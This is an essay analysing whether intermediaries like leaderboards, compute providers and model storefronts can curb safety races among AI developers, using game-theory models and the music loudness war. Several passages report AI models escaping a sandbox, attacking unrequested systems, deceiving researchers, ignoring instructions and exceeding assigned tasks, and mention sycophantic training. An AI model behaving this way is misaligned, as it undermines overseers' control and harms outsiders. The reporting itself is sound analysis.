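# Can Intermediaries Neutralize Races to the Bottom Among AI Developers?

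## Races to the bottom and the pressure on AI developers

In a race to the bottom, each competitor can gain an advantage by sacrificing something they all value. When they all do so, the advantage disappears and they are all worse off. This happened in recorded music, where many producers disliked overly loud records but made them anyway because a quieter record seemed to lose out when played next to a louder one. Once nearly all records were loud, loudness no longer made any of them stand out, and the music had lost some of its contrast between soft and loud passages.

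Employees of leading AI companies describe a similar pressure on safety. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement from July 2026, 1,386 of them said that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI development. To help with this problem, which no single company could solve, they asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

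Rivals in a race to the bottom can try to agree on binding limits, or a government can impose limits on them all. Sometimes an intermediary can also provide a way out. An intermediary is a party between producers and users that scores, hosts, sells or carries the producers' products. For example, music streaming services began playing every song at about the same loudness, which removed much of the reward for making loud records without asking any producer to make quieter ones.

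Intermediaries differ in what they control. Some only score products. Credit rating agencies grade bonds, and benchmark hosts run the tests and leaderboards that buyers use to compare AI models. A developer with a poor score may lose customers but can still sell. Compute providers rent out the data-centre capacity that developers use to train and run their models, so they can refuse service before a product exists. Distributors, such as app stores and broadcasters, carry the finished product to users. AI has two newer kinds of distributor. Model catalogues are storefronts through which cloud companies sell access to models from several developers, and model hubs are sites that host downloadable models uploaded by others. A large cloud company can be both a compute provider and a distributor.

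There is a race to the bottom for intermediaries to neutralize only if competition pushes AI developers to cut back on safety. The best evidence on whether it does comes from the developers' own policies.

### What developers have written about their rivals

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, manages the gravest risks of its models through its *Preparedness Framework* (version of 15 April 2025). The company counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The framework sets two capability thresholds in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model needs adequate safeguards before release if its capability is "High", and while it is still under development if its capability is "Critical".

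The same revision says OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's accompanying announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), attached four conditions. The company would first rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had changed. It would also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

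On one reading of the clause, the competitive one, OpenAI gave notice that its standards depend partly on those of its least careful rival, which is how a race to the bottom proceeds. The other reading concerns marginal risk, the risk that one more release adds to what is already out there. If anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, a strict safeguard at OpenAI prevents less harm than it did before, and relaxing it might be reasonable even for a company with no interest in market share. The third condition fits this second reading. But on either reading, standards fall if several developers adopt such a clause, because each developer takes earlier relaxations into account when setting its own safeguards. The promise to stay more protective slows this decline but doesn't rule it out. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause at once. By August 2026 OpenAI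 was rewriting the framework, so the April 2025 wording is evidence of how the company reasoned then and may not be its current rule.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dropped a pledge to pause development. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, the company set out the protections that each level of capability would require, and promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put them in place before reaching the next level. The third version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer includes that promise. Anthropic's main justification was a collective action problem: the level of catastrophic risk depends on what all the leading developers do, and a company that slowed down would fall behind. An executive told TIME, in a remark relayed by Semafor, that it made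 no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

The layout of the new policy reflects the same reasoning. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) puts recommendations for safety across the industry right after its introduction, and has an appendix on "Commitments Related to Competitors". Anthropic kept both in version 3.4, which took effect in July.

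These documents are imperfect evidence of a race, because a company that wants to loosen a burdensome promise has good reason to blame its rivals, and outsiders can't easily tell whether competition caused the change or was only an excuse for it. The rules these same companies ask for provide a partial check. Developers who cared little about safety would probably resist a rule that bound everybody, while developers caught in a race should welcome one, because it would let them have the safety they value without falling behind their rivals.

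By that check, the companies do look like participants in a race. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the industry needed to put egos and competition aside to deal with safety risks (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*). On 30 November, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, with proof of safeguards before each step up. They argued that cautious companies will fall behind without shared rules (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a commercially driven race to the bottom can make AI's risks more acute. He committed Anthropic to one step on its own, giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees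 have. He left limits on the rate of progress to coordination among companies, some forms of which are legally difficult without government support.

Asking for shared rules commits a company to little. OpenAI's November proposal did not specify who would check compliance or what would follow a breach. A leading company may also favor a rule because it would hold back challengers, and Amodei acknowledged that his company had been accused of this motive for advocating regulation. The employees' statement is harder to dismiss, since its signatories had no weakened policy of their own to defend.

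Evidence that developers have cut their testing is thinner. The news site The Decoder, covering the April 2025 framework, mentioned recent reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since releasing GPT-4. OpenAI said that it now improves models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and that its testing has to keep up, so it had built a growing set of automated evaluations. It also kept slower, expert-led "deep dives" to check that the automated evaluations measured the right things. A shorter review could be less thorough or just more efficient, and its length alone doesn't show which, but the pressure on the timetable is clear enough either way.

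### Restraint in the second half of 2026

Developers have also held back more than once. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment for tests). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited two reasons for the company's concern. In an incident involving Hugging Face, the best-known model hub, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. There was also preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the computing overhead of the additional monitoring at about 20%, a rough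 measure of what a less careful rival could save. In its November post, OpenAI dated a pause in training and testing to September and said it had come "at a real competitive cost".

The clearest case involves a finished product, OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). The launch had been due in October, and people expected the model to be much better at carrying out tasks without human help. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites the Wall Street Journal's account of internal tests, in which the model disregarded instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said OpenAI had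 to weigh the model's greater persistence in completing tasks against unauthorized behaviour, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026).

It's hard to say how much OpenAI lost by skipping the release. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two further models the week before, so it still had new products to sell. AI executives were also due to meet President Trump the next day, at a time of growing pressure over safety. A company in a race can evidently skip one release, but it's unclear whether it could skip several in a row while its rivals kept releasing models.

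Anthropic held back at an earlier stage, pretraining, which is the long first phase in which a model learns from an enormous body of data. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026) reproduced the passage on the discussion site LessWrong, in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. In it, Amodei says the delay was for better alignment and better security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). No incident had prompted it. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

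Readers on LessWrong were less sure. One asked whether the company had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the interval on later stages of training anyway. Another thought faking such a public statement would be dangerous because an employee would expose it. A third pointed out that Anthropic had also moved a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work, a sacrifice regardless of its training schedule. The outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic could in principle settle such questions, since Amodei's September plan assigned them to verify that a company keeps its safety commitments.

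Even if the delay is entirely genuine, it may reduce danger only slightly. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the group's model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which the group considers a slight underestimate. The postponement is this short because the company's other research continues while the pretraining run waits.

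The group expected more from a different measure in Amodei's essay, a waiting period between finishing a new frontier model and using it for AI research. Anthropic is trying 14 days, and Amodei suggested that the law might start at 60 to 90. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) calculates the delay to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. It uses the AI Futures Project's takeoff model, so its results are not an independent check on that model.

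| Measure | Modelled delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day waiting period, kept up throughout | about 2 weeks to full automation of AI research; about 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| 14-day waiting period | 37 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day waiting period | 126 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
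| 60–90-day waiting period | about 2 months to full automation of AI research; 3.5–5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |

These are medians from wide distributions, and a different model of AI progress could shift them considerably. Still, they explain how Amodei can call six weeks very substantial while forecasters count its effect in days, because he was measuring ground lost to competitors and they were measuring when the danger arrives. A company acting alone can lose a lot of ground while barely delaying the danger, which is a large part of the case for changing the payoffs (what each competitor gains or loses from a choice, given what the others choose) for everyone at once. People disagree about how much slowing would be enough. Lifland argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and probably an international agreement, while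 Amodei considers a halt both infeasible and undesirable.

### Where competition helps

Competition can also reward safety. A business that lets an AI agent work unsupervised in its own systems has good reason to pay for one that stays within its permissions, which GPT-6.1 Astra apparently did not do. Seen this way, OpenAI withheld a defective product, a decision that made sense commercially as well as for safety.

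Amodei calls his strategy of relying on such effects a race to the top. His main example is recruitment. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and after a few have done so, those companies become "much more interested" in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar influence. He judged these effects very strong, but he is describing his own company's success from memory, and in the same passage he granted that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real". In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI defended competition, arguing that it drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. An intermediary strong enough to discipline every developer could put some of these benefits at risk.

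Competition should do a fair job of making AI systems reliable but a poor job of preventing catastrophic misuse, because the two kinds of failure harm different people. If an agent deletes a customer's files, the customer bears the loss and can switch suppliers. If a model helps someone make a pathogen, the victims are not customers of any company in the supply chain, so the market gives the developer little reason to prevent the harm.

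### Four ways of cutting corners

"Cutting safety" covers several different things, and an intermediary that could discourage one of them may have no hold on another.

Developers can save time by testing less, and buyers have trouble noticing because a model tested for two weeks looks much like one tested for two months. A scorer that ran its own tests could reveal part of the difference, and a distributor could ask for proof of testing before carrying a model.

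Weaker safeguards save computing power, as the overhead of OpenAI's monitoring suggests, and lead to fewer refused requests, so some customers prefer the less careful product. Most of the harm falls on outsiders, so customers' demand for reliable products offers little protection against it.

Developers can also train models to give the flattering, confident, long answers that people like on first reading, but this makes the models less accurate and candid. Of the four, this is most like the over-loud record, because the trait helps a model win side-by-side comparisons only until every rival has it. It is also the one that a scorer can make worse, by ranking models according to which answers people prefer at a glance.

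Faster growth in capability is the hardest thing for intermediaries to influence. Developers achieve it by training larger models sooner and using each new model to help research the next. Anthropic's delay and the proposed waiting periods both address this. Most of this training and research happens inside the company, before there is anything for a benchmark host to score or a catalogue to sell. Compute providers are involved early enough to have an effect, but only on developers who rent data centres.

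## How an intermediary can change the payoffs of a race

Whether an intermediary can stop a race depends on what a rival gains by cutting corners, what it loses by doing so, and how much of the gain passes through the intermediary. A small game shows how these quantities are related.

Two rivals, A and B, sell competing products, and each chooses between restraint and escalation. Escalating means sacrificing something they both value, as when a producer makes a record louder or a developer drops a month of testing. A rival that escalates loses *c*. If only one escalates, it also gains customers worth *a*, and the other loses *a*. If both escalate, neither gains customers and each loses *c*. The table lists A's payoff before B's.

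| | B holds back | B escalates |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −*a*, *a* − *c* |
| **A escalates** | *a* − *c*, −*a* | −*c*, −*c* |

Suppose *a* is 5 and *c* is 2. If B holds back, A gets 3 by escalating and 0 by holding back. If B escalates, A gets −2 by escalating and −5 by holding back. A does better by escalating in both cases, and the same is true of B, so both escalate and get −2 each, when they could have had 0 by holding back. The game is a prisoner's dilemma whenever *a* is greater than *c* and *c* is greater than zero.

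Now suppose an intermediary removes the advantage of escalating on a share *q* of the market, called its coverage. A rival that escalates alone then wins only (1 − *q*) × *a*, so escalating leaves it worse off when that is less than the cost *c*, or when *q* is greater than 1 − *c*/*a*. If *a* is 5 and *c* is 2, the race stops once coverage passes 60%. If *c* is only 0.5, coverage has to pass 90%. Above the threshold, each rival does better by holding back, whatever the other does, so neither has to trust the other.

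The model is illustrative. Nobody has measured *a* or *c* for an AI developer, and real rivals differ in size and outlook. But it shows that coverage must be nearly total when a developer loses little by escalating. That is bad news for AI safety, because *c* excludes harm to outsiders, and any money saved by cutting safety reduces it, such as the roughly 20% computing overhead of OpenAI's extra monitoring. If the savings exceed the developer's own loss, *c* is negative and the threshold rises above 100%. Such a developer would cut safety even if it had no rivals, so removing the competitive advantage would not stop it.

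Rivals also act on how much of the market they think intermediaries cover, which may differ from the actual share. If intermediaries cover 70% but a producer thinks they cover 50%, the producer expects to gain 2.5 by escalating at a cost of 2, so it escalates. An intermediary that applies its rule quietly or inconsistently therefore restrains producers less than its market share would suggest.

### When the players are wrong about the payoffs

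Most races have more than two players. In *The Loudness War*, Vickers (2010) analysed competition among record producers as a social dilemma, the many-player form of the prisoner's dilemma.

Vickers also questioned whether the producers were in a dilemma, and presented evidence against the assumption that listeners prefer louder records or buy more of them. If loudness doesn't sell, *a* is zero, and a producer gives up nothing by making a quieter record. The producers would then be acting as if they were in a dilemma only because they were mistaken about their payoffs.

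Education can help players who misunderstand their payoffs, but not players in a real dilemma, who may understand their situation perfectly and still have every reason to escalate. Someone has to change their payoffs. In a companion essay, Vickers proposed that Apple do this by turning on Sound Check, the iTunes feature that evens out the volume of songs, by default. In the game's terms, this would raise coverage, because a default reaches listeners who never open the settings menu.

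AI developers would be harder to educate than record companies, which can compare the sales of loud and quiet records. No developer has yet won the biggest prize in AI, a lasting lead over everyone else, so there is no similar data to show that the prize is smaller than developers think.

### Normalization, admission rules and labels

Normalization adjusts products or scores so that one competitive trait no longer brings an advantage. A streaming service that turns down a loud song doesn't have to decide whether the producer behaved badly, and the song stays available. This makes normalization easy to accept, but it works only on traits that the intermediary can measure and undo. A leaderboard could correct its scores for answer length, for example, but couldn't restore a month of testing that a developer had skipped.

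An admission rule is a condition that a product must meet before the intermediary will carry it. It is a stronger tool because a rival that escalates loses its existing sales through the intermediary as well as the chance of extra ones. If a rival's existing sales across the whole market are worth *v*, escalating alone brings in (1 − *q*) × *a* but costs *c* plus *q* × *v*, so it is unprofitable when *q* is greater than (*a* − *c*)/(*a* + *v*). With *a* at 5 and *v* at 10, the coverage needed falls from 60% to 20% when escalating costs 2, and from 90% to 30% when it costs 0.5. An admission rule can even restrain a developer that saves money by cutting corners. If *c* is −1, the threshold is 40%.

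These figures assume that the intermediary catches every violation. If it catches half of them, it needs twice the coverage. They also assume that customers don't follow the refused product elsewhere. A developer with a good bypass (a route to users that avoids the intermediary) may lose little when a storefront turns it away. The intermediary loses its cut of every sale it refuses, and a competing storefront may take the sale instead.

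A label informs buyers but leaves the product on sale, so it affects only the buyers who consult it and care about what they learn. In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) model this without a government. Creators make either unsafe AI products or safe ones, which cost more to make. Users can adopt every product, adopt none, follow a free commentator whose advice is no better than a coin flip, or pay for a commentator who investigates and is usually right. Over time, creators and users copy the strategies that earn more.

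The payoffs in this model imply a coverage threshold much like the one above. Safe development pays when a large enough share of users follow the careful commentator. The less accurate the commentator, the larger that share has to be, and if the advice is no better than a coin flip, no share is large enough. With 90% accuracy, revenue of 0.4 per adoption and an extra safety cost of 0.1, the share has to exceed about 31%. If the extra safety cost is 0.2, the share has to exceed about 63%.

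Safe products survived across a wide range of conditions, but often only in cycles. When most products were safe, users stopped paying for advice and adopted everything. Unsafe creators then exploited them until careful advice was worth paying for again. In one version of the model, 38.6% of more than a million starting points led to a permanent collapse in which creators made only unsafe products and users adopted none. Players could escape the collapse in simulations that let them occasionally try a new strategy at random. Normalization should be less prone to these cycles because it doesn't rely on users staying vigilant.

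Intermediaries also need an incentive to investigate. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir et al., 2025) models commentators as self-interested players alongside users, developers and regulators. When users follow a commentator's advice, investigating is worthwhile for the commentator only if it costs less than the probability that a guess would be wrong multiplied by the total reputation at stake (what the commentator gains by being right plus what it loses by being wrong). When users ignore the advice, investigating is a pure loss. Neither condition guards against the conflict of interest that arises when a commentator is paid by the companies it judges, as credit rating agencies usually are.

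Labels work best when the buyer is also the person who would get hurt. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider selling to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. The businesses pay for these mistakes, and competition generally leads them to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profit. The provider may invest too little because it doesn't receive the full value of its investment. A minimum safety level raises investment, but a strict one cuts profits and could drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy deliberately left out catastrophic risks, where most of the victims would be outsiders.

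### When the winner takes everything

In the cases so far, a developer that escalates gains some market share. Many formal models of AI races assume a much larger prize for whoever finishes first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams, each of which has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. The enmity *e* measures how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0, where the team is indifferent to who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

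If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each team chooses a safety level of μ/(*en*), capped at 1, which is full safety. Here μ is how much skill counts relative to corner-cutting, *e* is the enmity between teams, and *n* is the number of teams. With μ and *e* both at 1, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving *e* makes the two-team race completely safe and reduces the five-team risk to 60%. An intermediary could try to make this race safer by reducing how much the losing teams lose, which lowers *e*, or by making skill count for more, which raises μ.

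Intermediaries that publish scores may instead increase the risk, because a public leaderboard shows each team roughly how capable the others are. When every team knows every other team's capability, the risk at full enmity rises to 67% for two teams and 83% for five, because a leader with a close rival has to give up safety to stay ahead.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) describes a race run over many rounds. Developers earn something in each round, and the first to finish collects a large final prize. Unsafe developers move *s* times as fast as safe ones but risk a setback that wipes out their earnings. They may also be caught and earn nothing for that round. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) interprets being caught as users refusing to adopt the product because of safety concerns, so being caught is a fair stand-in for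 an intermediary's refusal.

In a short race for a large prize, developers are collectively better off being safe if the chance of a setback is above 1 − 1/*s*, where *s* is the speed of unsafe developers relative to safe ones. But they tend to be safe only if the chance is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). If unsafe developers are one and a half times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. In the dilemma zone between them, all developers would gain from safety, but competition selects for unsafe development. The chance of being caught doesn't appear in either formula because a caught developer loses only one round's income, which is small compared with the prize. In a long race, regular income matters more than the prize, so being caught does discourage unsafe development.

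The simple coverage model fails when the stakes are high. Suppose that cutting corners can earn a developer a payoff of 5 from extra sales and 95 from a lasting technical lead. An intermediary that controlled every sale would still have only 5% coverage. Admission rules also lose most of their effect, because a developer can accept being refused today if it expects to dominate the market later.

Below the lower threshold, the model favours unsafe speed, but its measure of welfare includes only the racers' payoffs. According to *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), sanctioning all unsafe behaviour can suppress beneficial innovation, whereas sanctioning only developers who break a voluntary commitment greatly reduces unsafe behaviour without suppressing that innovation. A storefront could do this by holding each developer to its own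 published safety policy. But developers can rewrite their policies, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) also provides some evidence from human players. Pairs of volunteers repeatedly chose between safe development, worth one step of progress, and unsafe development, worth one and a half. Unsafe choices raised a player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Raising the maximum from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to how often players chose the unsafe option. Players chose it much more often after their opponent had done so, and falling behind also made them more likely to choose it. These patterns come from exploratory analysis after the planned hypotheses had failed, and volunteers in a short game may not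 behave like company boards. Still, the results suggest that reassurance about what a rival is doing may reduce unsafe development more than a penalty does.

### When everyone shares the disaster

Reassurance matters even more if one developer's recklessness can ruin all of them. Return to the first game, with *a* at 5 and *c* at 2, and suppose that if either rival escalates, both also suffer an expected loss of 4 from a possible disaster. A's payoffs are now these:

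| | B holds back | B escalates |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0 | −9 |
| **A escalates** | −1 | −6 |

A's best choice is now to do whatever B does. This is a coordination game, in which mutual restraint and mutual escalation are both stable. AI executives have described their own position in much the same way. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

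Partial coverage is more useful here than in the original dilemma. Without an intermediary, A holds back only if it puts the chance of B escalating below 25%. If an intermediary removes the advantage on 40% of the market, well short of the original 60% threshold, A holds back as long as it puts that chance below 75%. Restraint still isn't the best choice in every case, but it is much less risky.

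Economists disagree about whether a greater danger would slow such a race. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it would not. Tan models the race to artificial general intelligence, AI that can do all human cognitive tasks, and assumes that the winner takes nearly everything. A catastrophe would hit winner and loser alike, so the loss doesn't affect the decision to deploy. The right-hand column of the table shows the same effect. Both entries include the loss of 4, so a larger loss wouldn't change A's choice. Tan finds that a greater catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which rivals deploy at an expected loss. Tan proposes heavy private liability for unsafe deployment and an agreement to share the prize. Sharing the prize works much like removing the advantage of escalation, but it applies to the final prize, which intermediaries don't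 normally handle.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a more hopeful result. In their model, two firms choose how fast to advance while safety research progresses at its own steady rate, and the danger grows as capability pulls further ahead of safety. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is moderate, they may race or pace themselves, and if it is high, mutual racing is no longer stable.

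The disagreement is about whether one firm's restraint can affect what the other does. Tan takes the rival's acceleration as given, which puts A in the right-hand column from the start. Fudenberg and Koh let each firm see and answer the other's moves, so a firm that slows down can expect its rival to slow down too. This difference also helps explain why transparency is useful in Fudenberg and Koh's models but harmful in Armstrong and colleagues'. Teams that can respond to each other can use information to reward restraint, but when teams choose their safety level once and for all, the leader can use it only to see how much safety it must give up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, pacing becomes harder to sustain when firms can hide capabilities until deployment.

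*Racing to Ruin* adds uncertainty about whether the rival is rational or will never stop. If both firms can see immediately when the other has stopped, and each knows that the other is rational, neither continues once the extra profit no longer justifies the danger. If each strongly suspects that its rival will never stop, they race until disaster. An intermediary could help by reducing the profit from continuing, or by giving each firm reliable information about the other. But faster information can backfire at moderate levels of trust, because a firm may then prefer not to stop until it has proof that its rival has.

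Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies a race between three labs as a scenario, not a forecast, using inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The labs take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe during that transition. If a common rule limited the share of computing power that each lab spent on capability research, the transition would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 4.1%. One lab that adopted the limit alone would achieve much less, because its rivals would slow down only partially. The contest for the prize accounts for 65% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule in this scenario, but only 44% if the starting risk is 25%.

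Gan's results are discouraging for intermediaries that would check safety without limiting speed. In the model, requiring every lab to devote 25% of its computing power to safety, up from 5%, lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 53.6%. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026, provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed. Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from speeding up as it did before.

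The model does include a kind of normalization for capability. If every lab published its findings at once, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. Real openness falls short of this because labs publish late and keep some research private, and because their publications also reach rivals abroad.

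## How loudness is measured and evened out

Record producers compete through the master, the final version of a recording that they deliver for release. When people compare two versions of a song, they tend to prefer the louder one and mistake the extra volume for better sound. Streaming services eventually removed most of the advantage of a louder master by measuring each recording's loudness and subtracting the excess.

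### Why records grew louder

The habit of making records louder than their rivals is older than digital music. According to the recording magazine Sound on Sound, people usually trace it to an observation from the 1950s that customers played the louder records in a jukebox more often. The jukebox's owner often set the volume in advance, so a loud record stood out. Producers also asked for louder singles to catch the attention of radio programme directors. Later, when compilation albums put rival artists side by side, artists who found their song quieter than the rest insisted on a new master.

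Vinyl limited the loudness contest because a record cut too loud becomes unplayable. Some needles couldn't follow the groove of an early, very loud pressing of *Led Zeppelin II*, and a quieter version replaced it.

Digital audio has a different kind of ceiling, because each sample on a CD is a whole number between −32,768 and 32,767. A signal that goes outside this range has its peaks cut off, which causes distortion. Engineers call this clipping and call the ceiling 0 dBFS (zero decibels relative to full scale). But a CD will play no matter how close the music stays to the ceiling, so a producer can keep it there nearly all the time.

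Engineers do this with compression and limiting. As Apple explains in a technical brief for engineers, a compressor narrows the gap between loud and soft sounds, and a limiter is a fast, forceful compressor, often used only on the peaks. Suppose a song has an average level of −14 dB and peaks at −1 dB. An engineer who limits the peaks by 6 dB, which roughly halves their height, can then turn the whole song up by 6 dB. The peaks return to −1 dB and the average rises to about −8 dB. The song is now much louder, but its drum hits stand out less.

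The Waves L1, a software limiter from 1994, made this easier. It looks slightly ahead in the recording, so it can start turning the sound down before a peak arrives. White (2000) recalled in *Waves L2 Ultramaximizer* that the L1 could take the top few decibels off a mix without audible side effects and make a track sound louder even when it already seemed to be at its maximum. The L1 soon became popular with mastering engineers, according to Gearnews' *Waves L4 Ultramaximizer*.

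The average rock song of the 1980s had a level of about −17 dBFS. By 1995, many tracks on Oasis's *(What's the Story) Morning Glory?* averaged −8 dBFS. Metallica's *Death Magnetic* (2008) was loud enough to clip, and customers complained about the distortion. Some looked for the version in the video game *Guitar Hero III*, which didn't have the heavy compression.

For *'Dynamic Range' & The Loudness War* in Sound on Sound, Emmanuel Deruty measured popular recordings from 1969 to 2010, all scaled to the same peak, and confirmed that music had become louder. The range between a song's quieter and louder passages had stayed about the same, but the gap between momentary peaks and the average level, which limiting reduces, had shrunk.

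Engineers often made these records against their own judgment. *Is Loud Music Better?* (Inglis, 2011) described a business that thought it commercial suicide to release a CD with a wide dynamic range (the span between its softest and loudest sounds). Inglis found no evidence that louder CDs sold better. To test the belief, Inglis submitted three songs to a service that plays songs to anonymous reviewers in random order. Each song was submitted at its original level and turned down by 3 and 6 dB, and 80 people rated each version.

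The overall ratings for the three versions of each song were too close to tell apart. Secondary scores were mixed. For market potential, the jazz track scored higher at full level than at 3 dB down, while the electronic track scored 13% higher at its quietest than at its loudest. Three songs are a small sample, but the result fits Vickers's suspicion that loudness never did much to increase record sales.

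The preference for loudness may have mattered more in the studio, where artists and record companies choose between versions of the same song. In Stereophile's *Let Freedom Ring*, the mastering engineer Bob Katz wrote that most of them picked the over-compressed version because they feared the public wouldn't appreciate a quieter one. Katz thought this fear was mostly misguided, since radio stations' own processing made every record equally loud.

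Listeners may also have lost less than engineers believed. *Perceptual effects of dynamic range compression in popular music* describes a test in which people rated original recordings and more heavily compressed remasters. They showed no preference for the less compressed music, and their ratings varied considerably when they heard the same music again. The harm to listeners is therefore uncertain, but engineers who disliked the results still gave up something they valued.

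### Measuring loudness

Peak level is a poor guide to how loud a song sounds, because loud and quiet masters can have the same peaks. Streaming services instead use BS.1770, a standard that the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, designed for broadcasting. Its current version, *Algorithms to measure audio programme loudness and true-peak audio level* (2023), gives loudness in LUFS, which the ITU writes as LKFS. Values closer to zero mean louder sound, and turning a song up by 1 dB raises its reading by 1.

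The calculation begins with two filters that adjust the signal for human hearing. The first boosts high frequencies by about 4 dB to account for the acoustic effect of the listener's head, modeled as a rigid sphere. The second reduces deep bass. The ITU calls the combination K-weighting.

The next step is to find the average power of each channel by squaring the filtered signal and taking the mean over time. If *zᵢ* is the result for channel *i*, the loudness is

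*L* = −0.691 + 10 log₁₀ Σ *Gᵢzᵢ*

where *Gᵢ* is the weight of each channel. The left, right and centre channels have a weight of 1, and the two surround channels have a weight of 1.41. The separate bass-effects channel of a surround mix doesn't count. For ordinary stereo, the sum is just the power of the left channel plus the power of the right.

The constant, −0.691, cancels the 0.691 dB that K-weighting adds to a tone at 997 Hz, the reference frequency. A tone at that frequency that just reaches full scale has a mean square of one half, so in a single front channel it measures 10 log₁₀(0.5), or −3.01, the value the ITU specifies. In both stereo channels at once, it measures 0.

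An average over the whole recording would count the silence before and after a song, so the standard adds two gates. The meter divides the recording into 400-millisecond blocks, each overlapping the next by 75%, and discards every block below −70 LUFS. It then averages the power of the remaining blocks, converts the average to LUFS and subtracts 10 to set a second threshold. It discards the blocks below that threshold too, and calculates the song's final reading from the power of the rest. According to TV Technology's *New loudness metering standard*, the first gate removes the empty lead-in and the second focuses the measurement on foreground sound.

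The gates also keep producers from gaining loudness by padding a song with near-silence. Suppose half of a song measures −10 LUFS and the other half, a very quiet introduction, measures −30. Without the second gate, the whole song would measure about −13, and a service with a target of −14 would turn it down by only 1 dB. With the gate, the threshold is about −23, so the introduction isn't counted. The song then measures −10, and the service turns it down by 4 dB.

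Quiet passages above the threshold count towards the measurement, which slightly favours songs with contrast. A song that spends half its time at −19 and half at −10 measures about −12.5, so its loud half plays at about −11.5 on the same service, while a song that stays at −10 throughout plays at −14.

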